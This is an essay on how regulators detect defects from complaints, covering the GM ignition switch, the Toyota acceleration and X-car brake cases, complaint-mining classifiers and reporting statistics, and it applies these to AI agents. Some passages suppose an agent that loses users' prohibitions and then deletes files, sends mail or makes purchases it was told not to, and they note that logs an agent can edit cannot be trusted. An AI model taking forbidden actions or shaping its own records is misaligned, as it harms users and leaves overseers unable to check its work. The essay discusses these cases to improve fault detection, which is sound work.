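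His informal rules treated the switch's two symptoms differently. He automatically forwarded most complaints about airbags that failed to deploy, but gave engine problems low priority. He also favoured complaints about faults that occurred without warning. That could have helped a complaint about stalling at 65 miles per hour, but the rules were unclear on such cases. In the year or so before the recall, he forwarded only 27 of 926 complaints about the affected cars, or 3 percent. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags had not deployed. The specialised screeners closed those as well, noting "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

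Staff ran four statistical tests on the totals in manufacturers' early warning data, but they did not consistently work out what results to expect if no car had a defect. Without this baseline, they could not tell which outliers were due to chance. The employees who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics. One test gave different results when staff ran it twice on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers did not consider it a problem.

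The office relied on manufacturers to report accurately, which its director called the "honor system", and had never used its power to inspect their records. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury and did not admit it until October 2014, almost three years after staff had asked about inconsistencies. The office also missed reports it did receive. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format, which the office's filtering software could not read. The auditors identified 13 Cobalt field reports from 2012 and 2013 that might concern the switch, and staff had read one of them before the recall.

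Three screeners who handled airbag complaints had no training in airbags, and the office had originally hired one of them to review child seats. According to the National Law Review, NHTSA's review concluded that its staff had not realised that the airbags lost power when the ignition was in the accessory position. Without that fact, a stalled engine and an airbag that fails to deploy look like unrelated problems.

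The office's leaders disagreed about what an investigation required. The chief of the screeners wanted a complaint rate, a serious hazard and a root cause. The director thought the root cause was unnecessary, and NHTSA's lawyers said that severity plus either frequency or a root cause was enough to force a recall. Screeners therefore had to guess which issues the office would pursue. One told the auditors that he went by "gut feeling", and three hesitated to propose anything similar to an idea that managers had already refused. The managers preferred cases likely to end in a recall, partly because repeated failures to get one could damage their credibility with manufacturers.

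The office had supposedly stopped leaving decisions undocumented by then. After an audit in 2011, it agreed to record its panel's decisions, and the auditors closed that recommendation in December 2012. *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, the Inspector General's testimony to the Senate (Scovel, 2014), reports that the new records used one of two stock phrases for a refusal, "minimal hazard indicated" or "no actionable trend indicated". Screeners wrote much the same words on the airbag complaints. Of the 32 proposals that the office declined in 2013, 18 still had no documented justification.

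Limited funding explains some of this. The whole office had 51 staff and $10 million a year, according to Autoblog (2015). More staff would have given each complaint more than a few seconds of attention, but would not have helped the two employees who had the trooper's report and missed its main finding.

GM bears much of the blame as well. IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* reports that NHTSA's review accused the company of hiding information. The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything. In the same review, NHTSA admitted that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" explanations from others. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that the agency had enough information to identify a potential defect by 2007. The trooper's work supports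 that conclusion, because he needed only a wreck, five public complaints and a dealer bulletin. The office had the reports but filed them under separate headings, did not understand how the car worked, and left nobody responsible for an open question.

### What NHTSA changed

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations and set target dates up to June 2016. It had already begun to track each suspected defect in a system that combines data from different sources, and its crash investigators now attended every panel meeting. Staff were to look for links between a symptom in one part of a car and a failure in another, and to consider theories that contradicted their assumptions. If a possible fault was very dangerous but there was little evidence for it, the office could write to the manufacturer before opening an investigation. NHTSA also planned rules requiring the panel to revisit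 an issue or open a case when certain criteria were met. The Transportation Secretary appointed three outside experts to help, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Formation of New NHTSA Safety Teams* (2015).

The risk grid and the reorganisation of the divisions by manufacturer may have mattered as much. Since the reorganisation, the same division has received complaints about both stalls and airbag failures in a GM car.

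### One fault in an AI agent, several kinds of complaint

An AI agent could fail in much the same way. Suppose an agent condenses its record of a long session to save space and sometimes leaves out the user's prohibitions. One user finds that the agent sent an e-mail it was supposed to leave as a draft. Another loses a folder, a third finds unfinished code on a live website, and a fourth gets a bill for something the agent was told not to buy. The company's support staff file these complaints under e-mail, files, code and purchases.

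Suppose each of the four categories normally draws 20 complaints a month and the fault adds five to each. If complaints arrive independently, a category with no new fault will reach 25 in about one month in six, so none of the four increases looks alarming. The combined rise from 80 to 100 is easier to notice, because it would happen by chance in only about 2 percent of months. Sorting the complaints by whether the agent had condensed its record beforehand makes the fault clearer still. If eight complaints a month normally come from cases where it had, there are now 28, which would almost never happen by chance.

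Users could not report that detail, because they would not see the agent condense anything. It would have to come from the agent's logs, as the ignition position came from the Cobalt's data recorder. Someone would also have to suspect that the detail mattered. In the Cobalt case, the airbag investigator had the ignition reading but explained the crash another way.

The same fault could also remove a safeguard, as the switch did when it cut power to the airbags. If the dropped instruction was "ask me before deleting anything", the agent would delete the folder without asking. An investigator who read only the condensed record would not find the instruction and might conclude that the user never gave it.

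## Toyota's unintended acceleration and the X-car brakes: complaints without a proven cause

Investigators eventually traced the Cobalt complaints to a switch. In two other cases, drivers sent in thousands of reports, but engineers never found a part that explained most of them. Drivers of GM's 1980 X-cars said that the rear wheels locked too soon under braking, and drivers of Toyotas in the 2000s said that their cars sped up on their own. NHTSA sued GM without knowing the cause, but concluded that most of the Toyota drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

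### When broken parts are enough

The law does not always require proof of a cause. This rule comes from a dispute over GM pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. GM had fitted about 200,000 of them with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. When GM refused a government order to warn the owners, the government went to court with sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels. GM replied that the owners had overloaded their trucks, many of them with heavy campers.

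In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective if it fails in normal operation and the number of failures is "significant". The number need only be more than trivial, and whether it is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how much the part matters to safety. Normal operation includes the carelessness that a manufacturer should expect, such as modest overloading, but ordinary wear does not count as failure.

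The government does not have to explain why parts failed. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to prove that enough of those parts failed. The manufacturer can then try to prove that owners abused their vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen.

Even so, the government did not win outright. The trial judge had treated the cause as irrelevant, and the appeals court sent the case back because some of the owners' statements described badly overloaded trucks. GM's defence also had a weakness, because a plate on each truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels were rated for 5,500 to 6,700.

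### Four thousand reports of skidding

GM sold about 1.1 million X-cars for the 1980 model year. If a car's rear wheels lock before its front wheels, the car can spin. By June 1981 NHTSA had 212 complaints of mishaps that might have started this way. GM recalled about 47,000 X-cars that year and about 240,000 in 1983, without admitting a defect. NHTSA wanted GM to recall all of them, and the government sued in August 1983. By February 1985, almost a year into the trial, NHTSA had counted more than 4,000 complaints of probable premature rear lock-up.

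Twelve drivers with at least 20 years' experience each testified. All had lost control of an X-car more than once after moderate or moderately hard braking, and none had experienced this in any other car. Another 41 gave depositions. A NHTSA engineer read 109 declarations from other complainants and judged that three-quarters were consistent with rear lock-up. From these, a statistician projected that more than 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 complaints received by then would also be consistent with rear lock-up.

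The trial judge in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (Jackson, 1987) assumed that the other complainants would have given similar testimony and still ruled for GM. The appeals court agreed a year later.

The judges' main reason was that a skid, unlike a broken wheel, happens in any car if the driver brakes too hard for the road. The X-car drivers were in effect complaining that their cars skidded too soon. To judge that, a driver would have to know the grip of the road, the state of the tyres, the load and the exact force on the brakes. Starr (1988) noted in the appeal ruling, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, that 82.5 percent of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

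The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 cars of other models, a comparison that could have provided evidence of a defect that the drivers' accounts could not. In NHTSA's own tests on high-traction asphalt, 35 percent of the X-cars with the brakes still in use after the recalls locked their rear wheels first, compared with 92 percent of the competitors' cars. Nobody reproduced the incidents that drivers had described, even in the 71 tested X-cars that had been the subject of complaints. Near the end of the trial, a senior NHTSA official conceded that the agency had no engineering explanation.

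GM also produced accident statistics in which X-cars did no worse than similar cars. The government answered that driver error causes so many accidents that a rare brake fault would not show up in the totals. The objection was fair, but it left the government with little evidence besides the complaints.

Publicity had inflated the complaint counts. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. The agency did not mention that the test driver was on a slippery surface and had been told not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that NHTSA considered consistent with rear lock-up, 91 percent mentioned the bad publicity. Before the broadcast, only 124 complaints had concerned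 the 611,651 cars that still had GM's final brake designs. That rate was similar to the rates for cars that NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

The early complaints may still have been accurate for some of the cars. GM built X-cars with several combinations of brake parts, and its own records showed that the versions with the weakest rear braking drew the fewest complaints. GM had recalled many of the others by the time of the trial. But the government argued that the whole 1980 model was defective and did not try to prove a separate defect in the earlier versions, so the entire claim failed when the remaining cars tested well. Jackson wrote that the true reasons for the high rate of complaints before the publicity "may never be known".

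Starr did not rule out that complaints alone could prove a defect in another case. He also said that the government need not explain a failure, although a judge may hold the lack of an explanation against the government. When a failure has many ordinary causes, some evidence has to connect it to the car. That evidence might have been a test that reproduced the skids, or a complaint rate that was higher than that of similar cars before the publicity.

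NHTSA had earlier received more than 23,000 reports of Ford transmissions slipping from park into reverse, but it settled that case without a recall because it doubted it could prove a defect.

### How NHTSA counted the Toyota complaints

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power. In the 2002 model year, Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle, which a computer opens in response to signals from sensors in the pedal. In 2004 the defects office investigated complaints that these cars accelerated by themselves, and closed the case without finding a fault. In 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2009, petitioners asked it to look again, arguing that the number of complaints was itself evidence of a defect. The office refused each time.

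Meanwhile, the agency made much more progress on a different problem with far fewer reports, which contained a detail that an engineer could check. In 2007 it opened an investigation after five complaints from drivers who had pressed the accelerator on purpose and found that the engine kept racing when they lifted their foot. Investigators found that a loose rubber floor mat could trap the pedal, and Toyota recalled the mats. In 2008 one complaint and one company report led to a recall of Sienna minivans, in which a trim panel could trap the pedal.

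On 28 August 2009 a Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing four people. Investigators found the wrong floor mat melted onto the accelerator pedal. Three days earlier, another customer had complained of a trapped pedal in the same car. Toyota then recalled millions of cars with pedals that could become trapped, and others with pedals that could stick. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Toyota later paid nearly $33 million in civil penalties after investigations into whether it had reported these defects in time.

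Members of Congress asked whether the electronics were also to blame. NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers and reviewed ten years of complaints, as its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes.

Complaints had no code for unintended acceleration, and owners often chose the wrong component, so staff searched the narratives for keywords. The list, published in NHTSA (2011), includes "unintended" with "accel", and phrases a frightened owner might use, such as "took off", "engine roar" and "lurched forward". Of 426,911 complaints received between January 2000 and 5 March 2010, the search found 19,269. Staff read them all and discarded about four in ten. After they also removed older models, 9,701 complaints remained, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas.

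As a check, staff searched again by component code and found 146 Camry complaints that the keyword search had missed. The keyword search had found 958, so it missed at least 13 percent. NHTSA left out the extra complaints because they described much the same mix of incidents as the original 958.

Publicity greatly increased the number of complaints. Owners filed roughly 890 of the Toyota complaints in the almost ten years before the recall announcement of October 2009, and the remaining 71 percent after it. About 1,300, or 43 percent of the total, arrived in five weeks in February and early March 2010. In early 2010, 26 percent of the acceleration complaints concerned incidents more than a year old. Only 42 percent were filed within a month of the incident, compared with 64 percent of complaints of all kinds over the whole decade. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose as well.

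By the end of 2010 NHTSA had received reports of 75 fatal incidents, 64 of them since the October recall. In 22 of the 75, the car did not have an electronic throttle. The timing of the reports could not show that Toyotas had become more dangerous, just as a later surge in complaints about Teslas braking suddenly could not by itself show a rise in failures. Old incidents can still be real, though, and the Firestone publicity had uncovered many real crashes.

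### The wrong pedal

The drivers' descriptions were more informative than the number of complaints. Staff could establish the starting speed in 2,244 of the Toyota complaints. In 68 percent of these, the car was stationary or moving at less than 15 miles per hour when the incident began, and these incidents accounted for 85 percent of the crashes. Typically, a driver was pulling into a parking space, pressed what they believed was the brake, and felt the car leap forward.

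NHTSA concluded that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Its tests showed that a Camry's brakes could hold the car even with the throttle wide open. A fault in the car would have had to open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same time, without leaving a trace of either failure. Pressing the wrong pedal explains both the acceleration and the lack of braking. The pattern was also nearly the same across all manufacturers, and low-speed incidents during braking were the largest group among Camrys with cable-operated throttles too.

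The long runaways at high speed were rarer but more dangerous. NHTSA attributed them mainly to trapped pedals and did not blame the drivers. A driver who pumps the brakes with the throttle open loses power assistance after a few presses, and prolonged braking at speed can overheat the brakes until they barely work.

The argument about low-speed incidents follows principles from *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), a study NHTSA sponsored before electronic throttles were common. If nobody can find a fault in the throttle or the brakes, the driver most likely caused the incident. But this assumes that a fault would leave evidence. A seized cable usually does, but a software error may disappear when the engine is switched off.

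### What NASA and the crash recorders added

NASA's engineers looked for such an error by examining the throttle software and exposing the system to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. They found no electronic cause of large throttle openings. NASA published the results in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), and NHTSA summarised them alongside its own work.

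They did find a way one could happen. Each pedal sends two signals, which the computer compares. If one fails, the computer limits the throttle, and if both fail, it holds the engine at idle. But in some pedals, two specific electrical faults in the right order could make the computer accept false signals as valid and open the throttle. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had demonstrated this in a laboratory.

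NHTSA replied that pairs of faults that escaped detection should be much rarer than pairs that the computer detected and recorded. If undetected pairs were causing crashes, detected pairs should appear in Toyota's repair records, but investigators found no sign of them in nearly 430,000 warranty claims. They did find that tiny growths of tin had caused short circuits in a few accelerator pedals. The short circuits made the car jerk forward when the driver pressed the pedal, but the throttle closed when the driver let go.

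In 2010 NHTSA also inspected 58 vehicles after crashes that drivers had blamed on unintended acceleration. By then many cars had event data recorders, which store the last few seconds of speed and pedal use. In every low-speed case with usable evidence, except one involving a trapped pedal, the driver had pressed the accelerator and had not braked, or had braked only in the last second or so.

Some critics disputed the recorders' accuracy, so NHTSA checked them against separate instruments on a test track. The recorders worked in a car without faults, but the test could not show what they would store if the car's electronics were failing.

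The 58 inspections make it very unlikely that electronics were the main cause of the crashes, but they cannot rule out a few dozen cases. Suppose all 58 had yielded clear data and were a random sample. If electronics caused 5 percent of such crashes, investigators would still have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing none (0.95^58 ≈ 0.051). Five percent of the 1,038 Toyota crashes with a known starting speed is about 52.

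### The critics and the Bookout trial

The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies disputed both agencies' conclusions in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), after interviewing specialists in vehicle electronics. Its earlier *Update Report* had argued that unintended acceleration had several root causes, and that a car cannot fail safely if its computer does not detect a departure from the driver's commands. If there are several causes, ruling out one does little to exclude the others. The firm also accused Toyota, which had far more complaints than NHTSA, of trying to narrow the investigations. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), prepared for Safety Research & Strategies, attempted to replicate NHTSA's complaint and warranty statistics.

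The critics' best evidence came from a civil trial in Oklahoma in 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had run off a highway exit in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop a program that controlled the throttle. The throttle could then stay open with the driver's foot off the pedal. The same program ran some of the safeguards, so the computer might not record a fault. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

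Barr's testimony weakens NHTSA's argument from the repair records, because the kind of fault he described might not appear in them. But he showed how the failure could happen and had no physical evidence that it had happened in Bookout's car. The jury only had to decide what had more likely than not caused one crash. His theory also fits poorly with most of the low-speed crashes. If the throttle had opened by itself, the recorders should have shown that the accelerator was not pressed, unless the same fault had corrupted their data. The theory cannot explain similar incidents in cars with cable-operated throttles.

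Toyota (2011) attributed the reports it had investigated to floor mats, pedal errors and normal changes in engine speed. That is probably right for the great majority, but it is less convincing as an explanation of every crash. The critics had good reason to object to treating the lack of a trace as proof that the driver was at fault.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, addressed the same difficulty in 2012. Their *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* considered whether the criteria of the 1989 study were still relevant to modern cars. The committee thought NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigations, but was troubled that the agency had needed NASA's help to answer questions about electronics convincingly. The committee also wanted recorders in all new cars and a standing panel of outside experts.

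The Inspector General's audit of October 2011 focused more on record-keeping. The auditors found that the defects office often had no record of why it had decided for or against an investigation. It also had no set procedure for deciding when to call in outside experts or its own test centre to check what a manufacturer had said. Better records would have let outsiders see which explanations the office had considered before it turned the petitioners down, though they would not have revealed a cause.

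### When an AI agent's mechanism is unknown

Developers often cannot explain why an AI model chose a particular action. If a regulator or company had to identify the cause before accepting that an agent was faulty, it would accept very few cases.

For some kinds of misbehaviour, the rule from the wheel case would work well. Suppose a user tells an agent not to make payments and it makes one. If the agent log contains both the instruction and the payment, nobody needs to know what happened inside the model. A few dozen confirmed cases, from users who gave ordinary instructions, should be enough to call the agent defective. The company could still defend itself by showing that the users had done something bizarre.

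Other complaints about agents are more like those about the X-car skids. A user who says that an agent "gave up too early" or "changed too much code" may be right, but hard tasks and vague instructions can produce the same result in an agent that works properly, so a count of such complaints proves little without a comparison.

Rerunning the tasks from saved copies can supply one. Suppose investigators take 40 tasks that led to complaints and run each 50 times on the new version and 50 times on the old. If the new version changes files it should have left alone in 60 of its 2,000 runs, and the old version does so in only 8, the new version is clearly worse on these tasks. It may not be worse overall, because investigators picked tasks the new version had failed on, and the old version may have failed on others. To compare them overall, investigators would also need to run both versions on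 a random sample of ordinary tasks.

Toyota's drivers and NHTSA disagreed about what the drivers had done. An agent log can also settle this kind of question, since it may show exactly what the user asked for. Like a crash recorder, it helps only if it still works when the agent fails. A log the agent can edit, or a summary it wrote, is not an independent check.

The proof required should depend on the remedy. NHTSA's suggested remedy for the X-cars would have shifted braking towards the front wheels, and Jackson found that this could lengthen stopping distances. Rolling back an AI agent is usually quicker and cheaper than recalling a million cars, so a company can reasonably do it on weaker evidence than a court would want before compelling a recall. But the old version has faults too, and unless the company knows the mechanism, it cannot tell which of its other products share the new fault.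 It would have to keep counting failures after the rollback to learn whether it had removed the cause.

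## Finding defects in complaint text by software and statistics

NHTSA's staff could read thousands of complaints by hand for the Toyota investigation, but in routine screening at the time they had less than a minute for each one. Since at least 2012, researchers have tried to use software to do the first reading and flag faults that are becoming more common.

### From a narrative to an alarm

An owner might write that the steering locks while the car is turning. *Leveraging Unstructured Data to Detect Emerging Reliability Issues* (Kakde and Chaudhuri, 2016) shows how software can turn thousands of sentences like this into a count that someone can monitor.

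The software first cleans the text by dropping words such as "my" and "while", correcting spelling, and reducing related words to one stem, so that "driven" and "driving" both become "drive". It then turns each complaint into a row of numbers, one for each remaining word, which discards word order. Rare words usually get more weight than common ones.

To separate safety complaints from the rest, people first label a sample by hand according to set rules. *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products* (Bleaney, Kuzyk and colleagues, 2018) counted a review as a safety issue if the product had hurt someone, even someone using it incorrectly, or if a parent had stepped in just in time. It did not count speculation, such as a comment that a toy made in China was probably full of toxic chemicals. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, then learns from the labelled examples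 which words distinguish safety issues from other texts, and gives every new text a score.

Next, the software groups complaints that seem to describe the same fault. Kakde and Chaudhuri used a method that finds words that tend to occur together. In 5,259 complaints about one car model, it grouped "power", "steer", "lock", "indicator" and "light". They read the complaints in that group and found that the steering was locking and a warning light was coming on. A complaint can belong to several groups, whereas at NHTSA one that mentioned both a stall and an airbag had to go under a single heading.

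The last steps are counting and raising an alarm. Kakde and Chaudhuri used the first 36 months of complaints to estimate how often each topic normally came up per car on the road. This is the kind of baseline that the defects office's own statistical tests lacked in 2015. They then compared the actual count in each new period, C, with the expected count, B. If C was larger than B, they calculated

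F = C × ln(C/B) + B − C

and treated the topic as an emerging problem if F was above 1. With an expected count of two, four complaints give 0.8 and five give 1.6, so the alarm goes off at five, which chance alone would produce in about 5 percent of periods. For larger expected counts the figure is nearer 8 percent, so someone watching 30 topics with nothing wrong would get about two false alarms every period.

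The steering topic rose sharply from May 2008, but Kakde and Chaudhuri used old complaints and did not check whether a recall followed.

### Smoke words and product reviews

*Vehicle defect discovery from social media* (Abrahams, Jiao and colleagues, 2012) reported that sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is, was not effective at identifying defects in posts on car forums. That makes sense, since an owner can be angrier about a faulty radio than about faulty brakes.

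"Smoke words" worked better. These are words such as "skid" and "crash" that strongly predict a defect, according to F&I Magazine's *Manufacturers Mine for Vehicle Defects Online*. Automotive experts had sorted thousands of posts from Honda, Toyota and Chevrolet forums, and the software's classifications held up across brands. The software could roughly reproduce the experts' sorting of old posts, which is useful but is not the same as warning of a recall.

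Zhang, Niu and colleagues tried to predict recalls from forum posts in *Predicting vehicle recalls with user-generated contents*. Bleaney and colleagues cite a result, very probably from this work, that posts on the ToyotaNation forum predicted half of Toyota's recalls. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of predicted recalls that never happened.

Single words also mislead. Bleaney and colleagues point out that a child in a review may be "screaming in pain" or "screaming with delight". They combined smoke words with word pairs, star ratings and a numerical representation of meaning, and ran the resulting classifier on 100,000 Amazon reviews that were not used to build it. Of the 50 highest-scoring reviews, 33 (66 percent) described a real safety issue, compared with 16 percent of a sample of one-star reviews. An investigator at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC),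 which handles recalls of household products, had said that false alarms should make up no more than half of the flagged reviews, and the classifier met this standard.

It did much worse when it had to sort every review in a labelled set. Only 34 percent of the reviews it flagged were about safety, and it missed 29 percent of the safety-related reviews. Some errors came from negation, as when a parent wrote that a product "never had mold". An investigator looking for reviews to read each morning needs only the top 50, but counting a fault over time requires sorting every review, so these weaker figures matter there.

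Bhat and Culotta (2017), in *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, came closer to testing early warning. They trained a classifier on 2,010 complaints to the CPSC about children's products, with Amazon reviews as examples of harmless text, and ran it on old reviews of 137 products the CPSC had recalled. For 45 percent of the products, it found a review posted before the recall that described a hazard. Star ratings would not have helped much, because recalled products averaged 3.8 stars, compared with 4.1 for the others.

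On a hand-labelled sample of 448 reviews, 86 percent of those that Bhat and Culotta's classifier flagged as describing a hazard did describe one. But 97 of the 448 reviews described a hazard, a far higher share than among ordinary reviews. The results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the harmless reviews. If only one review in 100 described a hazard, the same error rates would make about four in five flags false, and a safe product with 100 reviews would get about four flags. The classifier may wrongly flag fewer ordinary reviews, because Bhat and Culotta chose some of the sample for words like "hurt". Even so, a single flagged review would be a poor reason to open an investigation.

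### What a classifier learns from past recalls

Cribs were common in the complaints Bhat and Culotta used, so their first classifier treated the word "crib" as a sign of danger. "Pampers" and "night light" were also among its ten strongest signs. Bhat and Culotta fixed much of this by reducing the influence of words that seldom accompanied a hazard in the reviews. Bleaney and colleagues similarly removed brand names because their classifier had become biased against large brands that had once had a well-publicised recall.

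Using past recalls as labels creates a bigger problem. Suppose someone in 2010 had trained a classifier to recognise complaints that lead to recalls. Complaints about keys switching off GM cars had not led to a recall, so they would have been labelled harmless. The classifier would have learned to repeat the defects office's mistake, and a test using the same labels would have counted the mistake as correct.

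Recalls also change what people write. "Recall", "recalled" and "cpsc" were among the 20 strongest signs of a hazard in Bhat and Culotta's improved classifier, and some customers who used those words may have been repeating the news. Bleaney and colleagues reduced this problem by using only Amazon reviews written before the recall date. But they found many of their examples by looking up recalled products, and those examples covered only some known hazards, with a bias towards mild ones.

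The way researchers divide their data into training and test sets can make results look better still. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* (2026), doubt the high scores in some studies of vehicle recalls because the tests often split complaints at random. A classifier can then train on complaints from 2014 and "predict" an event from 2013. Duplicates can also inflate scores, because a classifier could do well by remembering a text. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a test of classifiers on 16,626 NHTSA recall records, found that 39 percent of the descriptions of the safety risk were identical to another recall's, so it kept records with identical text in the same set.

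Labelling complaints by keyword can miss those that describe a problem in other words. In *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS*, Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to find complaints about driver assistance among 440,999 sent to NHTSA. They labelled a complaint as relevant if it contained a phrase such as "lane keep assist" or "autopilot", which gave 1,141 relevant complaints. A good score on those labels would mostly show that the model could find the phrases again. If an owner wrote only that the car had braked by itself on an empty road, the complaint would be labelled irrelevant.

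### A test on the GM ignition switch

Jones and colleagues searched more than two million NHTSA complaint records, going back to 1995, without using labels. They looked for models with an unusually high share of complaints about one component. If 30 percent of the complaints about a model concern its electrical system, compared with 12 percent for all vehicles, the model stands out however many were sold. The formula printed in the paper instead uses the model's share of all complaints about the component, which would not correct for sales, so it may be a slip. They gave more weight to differences based on more complaints, and raised an alarm only if the average over 180 days was clearly too high.

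They then looked back at 24 GM models recalled over their ignition switches. For 19 of them, the method would have raised an alarm before the recall, on average more than seven years earlier. The alarm for the Saturn Ion began in May 2004, and one for the Chevrolet Cobalt, based on 29 complaints in 12 months, began in June 2006.

This is less impressive than it sounds. The method produced 15,490 alarms from NHTSA complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year, far more than the few dozen investigations that the defects office opens. Models with any alarms had about eight each, so it isn't surprising that most of the GM cars had one at some point. Jones and colleagues picked out the relevant alarms by searching their summaries for "ignition", a word that nobody would have known to search for in 2004. They did not run the same search on cars that GM never recalled, which would have shown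 how often cars without the defect have matching alarms. They also count 18 alarms from 2001 to 2007 as occurring while GM knew of the defect, although they say its engineers learned of it in 2004 or 2005.

The Ion and Cobalt alarms are more convincing, because by then owners were reporting that their keys switched off the engine. An alarm in 2006 might have made someone read those complaints together. But the software counted each component separately, so it would not have connected the stalls with the airbags, the link the office missed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that one case cannot show how well the method works in general.

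Language models have only a supporting role here. Jones and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to summarise the complaints behind each alarm, but the summaries did not affect which alarms the method raised. Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, used a chatbot to extract the ways that parts fail and the effects of those failures from NHTSA's recall records rather than complaints.

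Little is public about the defects office's own software. The investigation records NHTSA publishes online include a field called "artemisId", evidently a reference number from an internal database called Artemis. It is unclear whether software now sorts the complaints or only stores them for staff to search. The office also uses complaints to check whether existing recalls are adequate and cover the right vehicles, according to a catalogue entry by NHTSA (2002).

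### The reporting ratio

Drug regulators also receive reports of harm without always knowing how many people used the product. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, gets around this by comparing the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for all the others. The same calculation works for AI agents. Here are invented complaints from one month:

| | Deleted files | Anything else | Total |
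|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other agents | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

If the four inner cells are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Reports of deleted files make up 15 percent of complaints about agent A and 5 percent of complaints about the other agents, a ratio of 3. Agent A easily meets a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which is that a ratio of 2 or more counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

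Calculating the ratio doesn't require exposure data. If agent A had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as likely to complain about everything, it would draw about twice as many complaints of every kind and the ratio would stay at 3. Jones and colleagues' comparison of shares relies on the same idea.

However, the ratio measures only the mix of failures, so an agent ten times worse than its rivals at everything would score 1. Unrelated complaints can also hide a fault. Suppose agent A's price goes up and 400 users complain about their bills. The 30 complaints about deleted files are now 5 percent of its 600 complaints, and the ratio falls to 1 although the agent deletes as many files as before. Publicity about deleted files raises the ratio, because it adds complaints to only one cell of the table.

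### Testing after every report

If an analyst recalculates a ratio after every complaint, the ratio is more likely to cross the threshold at some point by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that accounts for this. It checks whether any group's share of the reports is too large relative to its share of the system's users.

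For each group G, the starting assumption (the null hypothesis) is

share of reports from G ≤ β × share of users in G

and the test looks for evidence that the share of reports is higher. The factor β allows for groups that simply complain more. Suppose no group reports its problems more than 1.25 times as readily as the average user. If a group then has at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). Nobody can learn the figure of 1.25 from the reports themselves, so the analyst has to assume it or find other evidence for it.

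The version of the test that worked best resembles a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose a group contains 20 percent of users and β is 1.5, so that its expected share of reports is at most 30 percent under the null hypothesis. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.7, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.7. If the group's expected share is exactly 30 percent, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however often the analyst checks it.

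With ten groups and a limit of 200 for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 percent. If 60 percent of the reports come from a group, its stake passes 200 after about 30 reports. Dai and colleagues adjust the size of each bet based on earlier reports, which usually triggers the alarm sooner.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on past US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinations from government figures, and capped the chance of a false alarm at 10 percent. With β at 2, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Published studies did not identify young men as the most affected group until later. But Dai and colleagues had selected the reports that mentioned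 myocarditis. In 2021 somebody would first have had to suspect it, perhaps from the case studies doctors were publishing.

The second example used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated complaints. The harm was being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. With β at 1.2 and 115 groups, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who was most likely to complain. The first group it flagged had on average 1.65 to 1.70 times the normal risk. With β at 1.8, it needed up to about 16,400 complaints. The alarm came sooner when applicants with weak finances complained most, but the group it flagged had usually suffered less of this harm. The guarantee against false alarms covers only a group's share of the reports, not whether the complaints are justified.

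The groups can also be things other than people. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine, and for an AI agent the groups could be model versions, tools or kinds of task. The test will not flag a fault that affects every group equally.

### When the agent changes every week

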